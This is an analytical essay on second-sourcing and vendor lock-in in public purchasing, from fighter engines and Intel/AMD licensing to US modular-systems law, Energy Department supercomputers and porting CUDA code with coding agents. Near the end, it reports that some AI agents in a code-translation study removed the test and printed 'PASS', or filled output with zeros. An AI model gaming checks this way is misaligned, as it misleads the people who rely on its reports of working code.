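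Estimates of the savings vary widely. In a 1978 US Army study, Lovett and Norton put the average at about 11% for 16 military products. A year later, Daly and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses put it at about 35%. Both samples included purchases in which one company eventually won the whole order, so neither figure measures the savings from split orders alone. The larger difficulty is that researchers cannot observe what a sole supplier would have charged. They have to project its earlier prices forward, and a small change in the assumed rate of learning can turn an estimated saving into a loss. James Anton and Dennis Yao criticised much of this research on such grounds in a 1990 review.

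Willis Greer and Shu Liao (1986) found that competition between two military suppliers generally saved money when the industry had spare capacity, but not when it was using more than about 80% of its capacity. Companies with full factories have little reason to cut prices to win a larger share of orders. A government that divided its orders for accelerator chips during a shortage might therefore pay for a second supplier and get no discount.

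The best-known split order was for fighter engines. Pratt & Whitney's F100 was the only engine for the F-15 and F-16 and had serious reliability problems. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative, the F110, and in 1984 ordered 120 of its next 160 engines from the company. GAO told Congress in 2007 that the first four years of competition had saved about 21%. It also calculated that a second engine for the F-35 would pay for itself if competition saved roughly 10% to 12%. The Pentagon thought the savings too uncertain to justify the immediate expense and cancelled the second engine in 2011, after spending about $3 billion on it.

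The two results are compatible. In the early 1980s the Air Force had an unreliable engine and an unresponsive supplier, so it would have had good reason to want an alternative even if it saved no money. With the F-35, the Pentagon had to weigh a definite cost against a saving many years away. A laboratory deciding whether to pay for portable software faces the same choice, but on a much smaller scale, because AMD and others have already paid to design the rival chips.

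### Why a supplier may invite a competitor

Companies sometimes license a second source without any government asking them to. Andrea Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) argues that doing so can increase demand by assuring customers of quality. Customers care about aspects of quality, such as prompt delivery, that a contract can't fully guarantee. A sole supplier has little reason to keep its promises once customers depend on it, but it has to perform well if they can buy the same product elsewhere. Customers who know this will buy more, so the original supplier may earn more from a share of the larger market than from the whole of a smaller one.

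Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini's *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) makes a similar argument about price. Suppose a computer maker expects a new chip to bring in $40 million before it pays for the chips, but must first spend $10 million designing a machine around it. Once it has spent that money, a sole supplier could charge nearly $40 million for the chips, and the computer maker would lose almost all of its $10 million. The computer maker foresees this and chooses a different chip. If the supplier licenses a competitor and the price falls to $24 million, the computer maker earns $6 million and goes ahead. If the chips cost $14 million to make and the original supplier gets half the order, that supplier earns $5 million instead of nothing.

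The argument applies only while customers are still deciding. Nvidia's customers have already made the equivalent of the $10 million investment by writing CUDA code, so Nvidia has no need to reassure them by licensing a rival. A start-up with a new accelerator still needs to reassure its customers. A public buyer will probably find it easiest to get a second source, or the right to appoint one later, when it is one of the start-up's first customers.

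### Did the military give Intel a competitor?

According to a popular account, the Pentagon refused to buy any chip with only one maker, IBM followed the same practice when it designed its personal computer, and Intel therefore had to let AMD make x86 processors. Parts of this account are well documented.

The armed forces bought nearly all the early integrated circuits and, as the economist David Mowery has described, made suppliers share designs and enough manufacturing knowledge for another company to produce an identical part. AMD, founded in 1969, began largely as a second source for other companies' chips and advertised that it tested all its products to a military standard. According to an often-repeated recollection, AMD sold the military its copy of an earlier Intel processor, the 8080, for $700 when it cost 50 cents to make. None of this shows that a military rule caused the x86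 licence, and there is little evidence for such a rule.

The evidence about IBM is better, but part of it comes from AMD, an interested party. In its 2005 antitrust complaint against Intel, AMD stated that IBM had demanded a second source to avoid depending on one company. IBM launched its computer in August 1981, and Intel and AMD didn't sign their technology exchange agreement until February 1982. AMD's account could still be true, because IBM could have obtained a promise earlier. IBM's later conduct also suggests that it worried about supply. It bought 12% of Intel for $250 million at the end of 1982 and obtained the right to make some Intel processors itself.

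IBM was a private buyer, so the case is at most indirect evidence for public procurement. It fits Farrell and Gallini's theory well. In 1981 IBM could still have chosen a processor from Motorola or another company, and Intel needed the order. When Intel introduced the 80386 in 1985, a large stock of software already tied customers to x86, and Intel refused to give AMD the design.

AMD began arbitration in 1987 and started selling its own 386 chip in 1991, after reverse-engineering Intel's. In 1992 the arbitrator awarded it $10 million and a royalty-free licence for the Intel technology in that chip, and the California Supreme Court upheld the award at the end of 1994. Before AMD's chip went on sale, buyers had gone more than five years without a second source for the 386, although the older processors had a licensed one. A buyer that wants lasting competition should obtain rights to later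 versions while the supplier still needs its order.

### A copy or an independent design

AMD's early x86 processors were copies of Intel's. Its K5, released in 1996, ran the same programs but was AMD's own design, which made it an independent implementation. In 2003 AMD extended x86 to 64 bits, which a company that only manufactured Intel's designs could not have done. Intel then adopted the extension.

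| | Licensed copy | Independent implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing programs | Almost certain to run | Need testing |
| Design flaws | Shared with the original | Mostly different |
| Next version | Depends on the owner's consent | Each supplier can develop its own |
| Cost of creating it | Transfer, tools and qualification | A full development programme |
| Examples | Raytheon's AMRAAM, AMD's 8088 | General Electric's F110, AMD's K5 |

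A second supplier making the same design protects buyers mainly against a fire, a strike or a price rise at one company. It would protect buyers of accelerators less, because a firm that licensed Nvidia's design would probably depend on TSMC, as Nvidia does.

The two fighter engines show that independent implementations need a shared interface but can differ internally. Later F-16s had a common engine bay that could take either engine, although the two were different inside. The Air Force needed both companies to agree on where the engine stopped and the aircraft began, but it didn't need General Electric to copy Pratt & Whitney's turbine blades.

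### The American law on modular weapons

Congress has tried to make a modular open systems approach normal in defence procurement. This approach divides a weapon into components with defined interfaces, so that another company can replace one component without redesigning the rest. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires it "to the maximum extent practicable" in major weapons programmes that reached certain approval points after 1 January 2019. Since 2021 the requirement has also covered other defence programmes.

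The law covers only "major system components", such as a radar or a mission computer, that are likely to change with technology or the threat, or that the military expects to replace. The interfaces between them can be mechanical, electrical or in software. Under the text in force until December 2025, a programme had to verify that its interfaces followed widely supported consensus standards where suitable ones existed, or that the contractor delivered each interface in a form others could use. In the second case, the contractor had to supply a machine-readable description of how values pass between components, a comparison with existing standards, and an explanation of what each field means.

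Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development*, a major programme can't enter full development until an official finds in writing either that it has clearly defined interfaces and has arranged to obtain the necessary intellectual property rights in them, or that a modular approach isn't practicable. The programme must also identify the components it expects to add or replace, and describe the approach in its requests for bids.

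The government needs data rights to show a company's interface to that company's competitors. If a contractor paid for some or all of the development of a modular interface, the government normally receives "government purpose rights". These let it give the documentation to other firms for government work, including competing bids, but not for their private business. If the contractor paid for all of the development, the two sides negotiate compensation. The rights cover the interface but not the design of the component behind it.

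Congress changed the law in December 2025 through the defence act for 2026, which requires interfaces to be non-proprietary and machine-readable, according to War on the Rocks. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* describes the Senate's version as doing this "without specifying consensus-based standards". Military departments previously had to ensure that major interfaces used consensus-based standards as far as possible. They must now ensure that contractors deliver interfaces with enough documentation for a third party to connect its own component, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces*.

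The new duty is quicker to meet, because a programme doesn't have to wait for a committee to agree on a standard. But if only one aircraft uses an interface, even a well-documented one, suppliers can sell products built for it only for that aircraft. A supplier can spread its costs over many customers only if many programmes share the interface, and that sharing was the main attraction of the old wording.

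The House and Senate defence bills for 2027 would both make government purpose rights the default, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate's version is narrower and doesn't address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. This omission matters for accelerators because a chip maker usually supplies the company that holds the contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring had already warned contractors, in *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, to expect requests to buy such rights even in commercial products.

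A programme office could try to use this law to make CUDA replaceable. The definition of an interface includes software, and accelerators change quickly, so the office could argue that the boundary between its application and the accelerator is a modular interface. But the three sections do not require it to draw the boundary there, and most offices would probably draw it around the whole mission computer, leaving CUDA inside. The Pentagon also normally buys commercial software under the licence offered to the public, so it has no automatic right to Nvidia's code.

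### FACE and SOSA

Two standards show the usual limits of what military buyers require. Both come from consortia of government bodies and contractors at The Open Group, which also keeps the register of POSIX products.

The FACE (Future Airborne Capability Environment) standard divides aircraft software into layers, such as the operating system, the services that carry data and the applications. An application that uses only the permitted interfaces, many of them from POSIX, should move from one aircraft's computer to another with little rewriting. To have a component certified, the supplier runs the FACE consortium's test suite and assembles evidence for the requirements that the tests don't cover. An independent verification authority checks the results, and a certification authority then lets the supplier list the component in a public registry.

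SOSA (Sensor Open Systems Architecture) covers radars, cameras, radios and other sensors. It specifies the size of the circuit boards, the use of their connector pins, the networks between them and the messages they exchange, so a buyer can use boards from different companies in the same chassis. Suppliers advertise many boards as "aligned" with SOSA, but that is their own description. A "conformant" product has been verified and certified, so a buyer should ask for the certificate.

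Companies sell SOSA-aligned boards with Nvidia GPUs. A buyer could replace one with a competitor's board, and the power, cooling and network connections would still fit. But if the new board had an AMD chip, a program written in CUDA would not run on it. FACE has a similar gap because it provides standard interfaces for drawing graphics on a cockpit display, but not a common way for AI programs to use different accelerators. An avionics office would have to require one itself, for example by asking for the same source code to run on two makes of board.

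### How far weapons programmes have complied

The Pentagon has encouraged open interfaces in weapons electronics for 30 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) examined 20 programmes to find out how well the legal requirement to use a modular approach was working. Nine were major programmes, and 11 were on a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. Fourteen of the 20 reported using a modular approach to at least some extent, including all six Army programmes.

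The count relies on the programmes' own reports, and their approaches varied greatly. The Army's programme for a new long-range assault aircraft used data on which parts are expensive to maintain to decide where open standards would save the most. Some other programmes mainly wanted to exchange data with other systems, which doesn't necessarily make their own parts replaceable. Officials in the B-52 bomber's radar programme decided that opening up an existing proprietary design would cost too much, and limited the open interfaces to displays and a system for distributing information.

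None of the 20 programmes had formally analysed the costs and benefits of a modular approach. Programme managers answer for this year's budget and schedule, but about 70% of a weapon's lifetime cost comes from operating and maintaining it. GAO found that near-term costs largely drove their decisions unless a senior official told them to adopt a modular approach. The research centre has the same problem with portable code.

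Most programmes also left key elements of the approach out of their planning documents. The military departments hadn't worked out how much money and expertise they needed, and the Pentagon's process for coordinating programmes didn't ensure that they would share components. GAO made 14 recommendations, including one for a process to analyse costs and benefits, and the Pentagon agreed with them.

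These findings weaken the case for copying the law as it stands. A buyer can say that an approach wasn't "practicable" without calculating what it would have saved. A civilian government that wanted portable AI software could ask for that calculation before accepting the excuse.

### The Pentagon's AI purchases in 2026

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced acquisition reforms that included a demand for second sources. Contractors are to maintain "at least two qualified sources for critical program content" to prevent lock-in, according to *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026), which treats this as mandatory and applies it to AI. The effect would depend largely on what counts as critical content and as a source. Two companies selling boards with Nvidia GPUs might satisfy the wording while leaving the programme dependent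 on Nvidia.

Bright and colleagues also recommend containers, Kubernetes and ONNX, and mention Intel's oneAPI and AMD's ROCm as ways to depend less on CUDA. They are too optimistic about some of these tools. For example, they cite Nvidia's Kubernetes plug-in as a way to avoid dependence on particular hardware, but it gives programs consistent access only to Nvidia's GPUs.

On 9 January 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that requires programme managers buying AI to enforce modular architectures (Department of War, 2026). They must obtain interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. New models must be ready for military use within 30 days of public release, and the strategy makes this a primary criterion for buying models. An office that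 has to rebuild its system for each new model could hardly meet that deadline, so the rule should encourage replaceable models.

The passage on computing power is much less specific. It promises heavy investment, partnerships with private companies and technical standards for secure data centres. It doesn't mention accelerator interfaces or a second make of chip.

A dispute soon tested how replaceable the models were. Anthropic had supplied the first frontier models on the military's classified networks, and it refused to drop contract terms against their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads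 off Anthropic by October*). He said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model".

Six and a half months is fast for a military system, but a long time to be without a ready alternative in a war. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as a success. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited media reports that it was struggling to remove Anthropic's models from essential systems. Both accounts suggest that the interface was only part of the work. A new model can accept the same requests and still give different answers, so users must test it on their own tasks.

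The Pentagon has since spread its purchases. In May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, at the end of August. An official told Vincent in September that the portal still had no programming interface, so staff couldn't build their own agents on it. Staff could choose between models in a chat window but couldn't write one program and run it with each model.

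These measures reduce dependence on a model's maker, but none of them covers the accelerator interface. A department could use models from three companies that all run on Nvidia's chips. That matters most for a drone or a radar that carries its own accelerator, because the military owns the hardware and has to replace it when the chip goes out of production. Section 234 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, in the text published by Bill Sponsor, concerns a study of the department's electronics requirements. Such a study could count how many military programs run on only one make of accelerator.

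### Is defence too small to matter?

Sceptics argue that the armed forces buy too few chips, with too many special requirements, to influence commercial makers. Spending figures support the claim about volume. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 fiscal year, mostly for drones and other vehicles. If it spent a tenth of that on Nvidia's accelerators, the purchases would equal about one day of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

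The military's special requirements add to the difficulty. It wants boards that survive heat and vibration, and it wants to buy the same part for decades, whereas Nvidia brings out a new generation roughly every year or two. SOSA got rival companies to make compatible boards partly because those companies specialise in military electronics and couldn't ignore their main customers. Nvidia can ignore military buyers because they aren't its main customers.

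An earlier Pentagon programme, VHSIC, supports the sceptics on chips but not on interfaces. It began in 1980 and spent roughly $1 billion over the decade on very fast chips for weapons. The programme advanced more slowly than commercial makers, and its chips had little effect on the wider market. But it also produced VHDL, a language for describing how a chip works, so that another company could make a replacement years later. The Pentagon required contractors to document custom chips in VHDL, the IEEE made it a standard in 1987, and several software companies sold tools that used it.

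VHDL's main rival was Verilog, a proprietary language owned by the software company Cadence. In 1990 Cadence opened Verilog to other companies, a decision that engineers usually attribute at least partly to competition from VHDL. The military requirement for VHDL therefore probably helped to open Verilog, which the Pentagon had never required. Both languages are still in use, with tools from several suppliers.

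Conditions were more favourable for opening Verilog than they are for opening CUDA. Design software was a small market in which defence contractors were important customers, and Cadence could keep selling its tools after it opened the language. Nvidia would risk losing chip sales, which are worth far more. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think the Pentagon could make Nvidia open CUDA.

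The Pentagon could put military money to more practical use by requiring the software its contractors write to run on two makes of chip. That software will outlive several generations of accelerators, so the Pentagon has a strong reason of its own to want portable source code, and it could set the requirement without asking Nvidia for anything. Contractors would then need better compilers and libraries for SYCL, Triton or similar languages, and would have a budget to pay for them.

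## Buying supercomputers of different makes and moving software between them

The US Energy Department has supported competition among chip makers for years without requiring a common interface. It buys supercomputers with different makes of accelerator, and no chip maker has to open its interface or adopt a rival's. A program that the department's scientists wrote for one machine may therefore not run on the next, so the department pays for software that runs on all of them.

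### One tender, two architectures

In 2014 three of the department's laboratories, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, were buying three supercomputers through a joint tender called CORAL. Coghlan and Bland (2014) explained the plan to a government advisory committee in *Acquisition of the next generation Leadership Systems*. Oak Ridge and Argonne would get different architectures. The laboratories expected this to encourage price competition and new ideas, and to limit the harm if a technology failed or a supplier ran into trouble.

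The laboratories let bidders choose which chip to use. They set few mandatory requirements, worded them so that very different designs could qualify, and gave the most weight to speed on scientific programs. They made diversity a separate criterion and judged the bids in pairs. Suppose three bids score 90, 87 and 82, and the first two share an architecture. A buyer that insisted on diversity would take the bids scoring 90 and 82 instead of the two highest-scoring bids, giving up five points.

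The tender produced Summit at Oak Ridge, Sierra at Livermore and Aurora at Argonne, according to insideHPC's *DOE Issues RFP for Exascale Supercomputers* (2018). Summit and Sierra were IBM machines with Nvidia GPUs, while Argonne chose Intel. The laboratories had wanted two architectures in case one ran into trouble, as Aurora did. Intel cancelled the processor planned for it, redesigned the machine around GPUs and finished installing it in 2023, about five years late. In the meantime, the department's scientists had a leading machine in Summit, which had started up in 2018.

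A second tender, CORAL-2, followed in April 2018. It was worth up to $1.8 billion and called for machines capable of a quintillion calculations a second. *DOE Shifts Exascale Plans into High Gear* (Feldman, 2018) reports that Oak Ridge's machine had to differ in architecture from Argonne's, while Livermore's could use either architecture or a different one.

| Machine | Laboratory | First in the TOP500 ranking | Accelerators | Maker's main interface |
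|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Oak Ridge | 2018 | Nvidia | CUDA |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | Nvidia | CUDA |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 2022 | AMD | HIP |
| Aurora | Argonne | 2023 | Intel | SYCL |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | AMD | HIP |

AMD probably won twice because its bids offered more for the money. The diversity rule doesn't explain the wins, because Aurora used Intel's chips and Oak Ridge could therefore have satisfied the rule by buying from Nvidia again. The laboratories could accept AMD's bids only because they were willing to move their programs off CUDA. As a result, AMD gained customers for more than 80,000 accelerators when few companies wanted them. El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, shares most of its design with the MI300X, which AMD then sold to cloud companies.

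The approach also depends on having enough bidders. The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals* said the government likes to have two major architectures from two well-funded contractors, and used to like having three. A later article in The Next Platform argued that such machines had never been an easy way to make money and predicted few bids for the next large one, at the department's computing centre in Berkeley. That order went to Dell and Nvidia. In 2023 Intel cancelled the planned successor to Aurora's GPU, so Aurora's users will have to move their software again when the machine retires.

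### Paying for portable software

The department began preparing its programs before it had chosen the machines. Its Exascale Computing Project ran from 2016 to 2024 and cost about $1.8 billion, roughly as much as Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together. It paid for about two dozen scientific applications and about 70 shared software products, and it gave six chip and computer makers $258 million for hardware research. Much of the money went toward better science rather than portability, so the total is an upper limit on what portability cost.

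Two of the most important products were Kokkos, from Sandia National Laboratories, and RAJA, from Livermore. Both are open-source C++ libraries that began before the project. A programmer using Kokkos writes the body of a loop once and states the range it covers. At compile time, Kokkos turns the loop into a CUDA kernel for Nvidia's chips, a HIP kernel for AMD's, or a SYCL kernel for Intel's. It can also change how an array is laid out in memory, because a layout that suits a GPU may be slow on an ordinary processor.

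Kokkos runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, so it doesn't need Nvidia to adopt a new standard. A mandate for SYCL works well only if someone maintains a good SYCL compiler for Nvidia's hardware. But Kokkos needs somebody to write and maintain a back end for every new family of chips. The Energy Department has paid for most of that work so far, and other buyers use the result for free.

Programs written with these libraries have run at respectable speeds. K-Athena, the gas simulation that scored 62.8% for portability, uses Kokkos. Joshua Davis and colleagues at the University of Maryland compared several ways of writing one program for Nvidia and AMD supercomputers and found Kokkos and RAJA among the most consistent. WarpX, a particle-accelerator simulation that the project funded, uses a similar library. In 2022 its developers won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing,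 with runs on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on Fujitsu's processors.

These libraries are mainly for simulation programs in C++. They are of little use to an AI researcher who works in PyTorch, and a group with a large Fortran program must translate it into another language before using them.

### LUMI: what happened when CUDA was not there

The LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, shows how this policy affects ordinary users. EuroHPC JU and a group of European countries bought it from HPE for about €145 million, and its GPUs opened to general use in early 2023. It has nearly 12,000 AMD MI250X accelerators and no large set of Nvidia ones, so researchers with CUDA programs had to port them.

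How much work this took depended on the program. Teams with code in C++ and CUDA could convert it with AMD's HIPIFY tool and then fix what the tool had missed. The developers of GROMACS, a widely used program for simulating molecules, used SYCL to run it on LUMI's GPUs. Fortran groups often had more trouble. Many had used OpenACC, in which notes in the source code tell a compiler which loops to run on the GPU. On LUMI, only HPE's Fortran compiler supported OpenACC, so some groups switched to OpenMP, which was more widely supported.

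PyTorch programs mostly ran with few changes, but some related tools lagged. FlashAttention, which speeds up the most compute-intensive step in a language model, reached AMD's chips later and in an older version. LUMI's drivers also limited users to old releases of AMD's ROCm software for long periods, because HPE had to approve new drivers for the whole machine. A buyer could reduce such delays by writing a deadline for driver updates into the contract.

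People also gained skills by using LUMI. Silo AI, a Finnish company, learned to run large jobs on AMD's hardware while using LUMI to build language models for Nordic languages with university researchers. In 2024 AMD bought the company for about $665 million. Simcoe and Toffel found a similar pattern with green buildings, where skills learned for public projects spread to private ones, though in this case the supplier itself hired the people with the skills.

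### Training the same model on AMD and Nvidia chips

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit organisation, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its open language model OLMo twice, once on LUMI and once on a cluster of Nvidia A100s, to make sure that its code worked on both. In a February 2024 paper, the institute reported that the two models had nearly identical scores on its evaluation tests after training on 2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

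| | LUMI | Nvidia cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Up to 1,024 AMD MI250X | 216 Nvidia A100 |
| Electricity used by the accelerators | 135 MWh | 104 MWh |
| Quality after 2 trillion tokens | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |

The result showed that a PyTorch program could train a good model on either make, though the AMD run used 30% more electricity. MosaicML, which ran the Nvidia cluster, had found in 2023 that an AMD MI250 trained language models at about 80% of the speed of a 40 GB A100. The Allen Institute could use either make because its code was portable, and it then chose Nvidia's H100s to train OLMo 2.

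AMD's position has improved since then. In November 2025 the American start-up Zyphra released ZAYA1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters trained entirely on AMD hardware, using 1,024 MI300X chips. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that their firm, SemiAnalysis, once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia because AMD's software was broken. By July 2026 the firm gave AMD a great chance, provided that AMD solved its production problems and gave its programmers more GPUs. In SemiAnalysis's tests, AMD's chips had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3, a recent Chinese language model.

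A public buyer should look closely at testing, where AMD still lagged Nvidia. Changes to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, must pass tests before its maintainers accept them. AMD aimed to have 90% as many of these tests as Nvidia by July but missed the target because its managers kept moving test machines to other work. In another project, which runs language models on Kubernetes, AMD's network card had none of the nightly tests that Nvidia's had. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers were willing to add the tests but didn't have enough machines.

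Public computing centres that already own AMD chips could help with this cheaply by lending a few to projects such as vLLM and PyTorch for nightly tests. This would benefit every AMD customer, including the centres.

### Do public buyers still want variety?

The Energy Department still buys machines based on both AMD and Nvidia chips. On 27 October 2025 it announced two AMD-based machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), Lux and Discovery (Department of Energy, 2025). ORNL gave dates of 2026 for Lux and 2028 for Discovery. A day later the department announced two Nvidia machines at Argonne, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Equinox will have 10,000. Oak Ridge and Argonne therefore still have different architectures, but Argonne has switched from Intel to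 Nvidia.

The method of buying has changed more than the result. In CORAL, the laboratories compared all the bids together and scored diversity. MeriTalk reported that the AMD machines come from a public-private partnership with more than $1 billion of investment, in which the two sides share the computing power. This is meant to shorten construction from years to months. But a company that pays for part of a machine also has more say over its design, so the department will find it harder to demand portable software from a partner than from a bidder.

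Nvidia is winning most of the new systems in Europe. In June, NVIDIA (2026) counted 35 supercomputers in development with its technology across 23 countries, and said that it powered over 90% of Europe's "AI factory" construction. AI factories are public AI computing centres, much smaller than the planned gigafactories. The largest machine it described in detail, IT4LIA in Italy, will have more than 8,000 of its GPUs, and Sweden's Mimer will have 400. The count of 35 is the seller's own and mixes national machines with European ones. Nvidia also says its technology is in more than 400 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, but in past years that figure has included machines whose only Nvidia parts were network equipment.

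AMD has done better with machines meant for simulation as well as AI. France's Alice Recoque, which EuroHPC JU is buying, and Herder in Stuttgart will use AMD's MI430X. So will Discovery, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. AMD gave the chip the fast double-precision arithmetic that Nvidia had cut back. Public laboratories were a large enough customer for AMD to build a chip for them, although they were too small to change Nvidia's plans.

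EuroHPC JU has published several tenders for smaller machines in 2026. One of them, *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “MeluXina-AI”* (2026), for an €80 million machine in Luxembourg, lists six areas in which bids should beat existing systems. These include ease of use, versatility and energy efficiency, but not open interfaces or portability. Versatility here means adapting to new uses of AI, so a machine that runs only CUDA could do well on it.

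EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer* (2026), for a Dutch machine worth about €64 million, calls for "programmability and usability". Nvidia could fairly claim to lead on both, since more programmers know CUDA than any rival platform, so these terms favour the incumbent unless the detailed criteria define them differently. EuroHPC is buying the machine through a competitive dialogue, in which it discusses possible solutions with up to ten candidates before they make final bids. It therefore has a good opportunity to find out which candidates could run its users' programs on a second make of chip. The gigafactory tender does mention lock-in and open-source software, although it awards few points for them.

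Industrial users often run commercial simulation packages without having the source code, so they can use a second make of chip only if the package's vendor supports it. The consortium in EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance to Upgrade INNOVATE* (2026), a tender for an Italian machine, includes an insurer, a gas-network company and a motorway operator. A buyer with many users like these should ask the vendors which chips they support before it chooses the hardware.

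The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, rents computing time from private companies and offers it to start-ups and researchers at a subsidised price. In its first round, in January 2025, it accepted ten companies, which offered 18,693 accelerators in total. Companies could offer several makes of chip, and they had to match the lowest bid for each type. The accepted chips came from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, and a later round added Google's TPUs.

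Nvidia's H100 and H200 made up 14,376 of IndiaAI's first 18,693 chips, or 77%. IndiaAI gave its users a choice of hardware, but a start-up with CUDA code would naturally choose chips that ran it. The price rule also created more competition between suppliers of the same chip than between chipmakers. IndiaAI could test demand for the alternatives by paying for a user's first port to another make, or by offering a larger subsidy for less popular chips.

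### Is portable code slower?

Critics of portable software say that a program written to run on every chip will not be fast on any of them. The best way to check is to run the portable program and a native one on the same chip, because differences in hardware speed would also affect a comparison between two makes of chip.

In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026) moved NICAM, a Japanese climate model, from Fortran with OpenACC to Kokkos and timed the same simulation on one accelerator.

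| Version | Accelerator | Total time | GPU time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran with OpenACC | Nvidia GH200 | 81.0 s | 441.6 ms |
| Kokkos | Nvidia GH200 | 47.3 s | 320.6 ms |
| Kokkos | AMD MI300A | 52.6 s | 349.1 ms |

On the same Nvidia chip, the portable version was 1.71 times as fast as the old one. The old version used OpenACC instead of hand-written CUDA, and much of the gain came from reorganising the program to copy data less often. The result therefore doesn't show that portable code is faster than native code, though moving to portable code can be a chance to fix old inefficiencies.

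The program ran on AMD's MI300A at 90% of its speed on Nvidia's GH200. If the MI300A cost a fifth less, it would do about 12% more work for the money. The program could have run faster on the MI300A, which can move data from memory faster than the GH200. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for this, the program used AMD's hardware only about 70% as well as Nvidia's. They had kept the block sizes chosen for Nvidia's chip, so further tuning may close some of the gap.

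*Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026) describes moving Awkward Array, a library that particle physicists use for irregular data, to AMD's chips. A direct port of a well-tuned CUDA kernel ran 5 to 10 times slower on AMD's hardware. After the team split some kernels and changed how they read memory, the AMD versions matched the CUDA ones. A buyer who tested only the direct port could have rejected the AMD chip because of poorly tuned software.

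The objection therefore holds for careless ports and for programs that use a chip's newest features, but it is much weaker for programs tuned for each make of machine. Tuning used to need scarce experts, so it matters whether AI can now do it.

### What coding agents can do in 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a program, compiles it, runs it and corrects its own mistakes. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by scientists, made before such agents existed, that adapting software could cost more than $11 million per 100,000 lines. At that rate, adapting NICAM's 140,000 lines would have cost over $15 million.

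The NICAM team used Anthropic's Claude Code, and the tokens would have cost $5,589 at list prices. The agent wrote all of the new model code, about 35,000 lines, while the researchers approved its plans and checked its results. They sent it 797 instructions over 23 active days but didn't record their own hours. Even if three people had worked on the project full time for four months at $15,000 a month each, the total would have been under $200,000, or little more than 1% of the older estimate.

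NICAM was a favourable case because its code was tidy, its OpenACC directives already marked the parallel loops, and the port covers only one configuration of the model. Human review limited the pace more than the agent did, because people couldn't inspect code as fast as the agent wrote it. At one point every part had passed its own test, but the complete model calculated the wrong heat radiation at the surface because the agent had left out a setup step. The researchers found the error only by running the whole model and checking its energy budget.

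Shen and colleagues had agents translate 30 small GPU programs among CUDA, SYCL and OpenMP, using three open-weight models. Depending on the model, between 79% and 95% of the translations compiled, ran and reported no failure. A stricter check by another AI model lowered this to between 69% and 86%. About one in six of the translations that had first passed was wrong, including those from an older translation system tested alongside the agents. Some of the wrong ones filled the output with zeros, and others printed "PASS" after removing the test.

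SYCL was the hardest language to translate into. One model succeeded 97% of the time when translating from SYCL but only 75% when translating into it, probably because its training data contained far less SYCL code than CUDA. The test may exaggerate the difference, since it used a SYCL compiler from 2021 and a much newer CUDA one. It also didn't measure the speed of the translated programs.

Moving from CUDA to AMD's HIP is easier because the two are similar. *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026) describes adding AMD support to Octopus, a program that simulates electrons in molecules and solids, mostly with simple text substitutions. AMD reported that its conversion tool, HIPIFY, kept up to 81% of the CUDA code in the company's own test of one radio-signal program. *Claude Code Ports NVIDIA CUDA to AMD ROCm in 30 Minutes* reports that a Reddit user moved a whole CUDA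 back end with an agent in half an hour.

Large programs remain harder to translate than small ones. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) names build systems and links between files as the main obstacles to translating a complete project. A program may compile only with particular versions of a dozen libraries, one of which may exist only for CUDA.

Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, asked Claude Code to move ten PyTorch research projects from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs. Eight of the migrated projects worked as well as the originals. The agent's tokens cost between $2 and $23 per project, and the typical migration took about two hours of the agent's time. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average.

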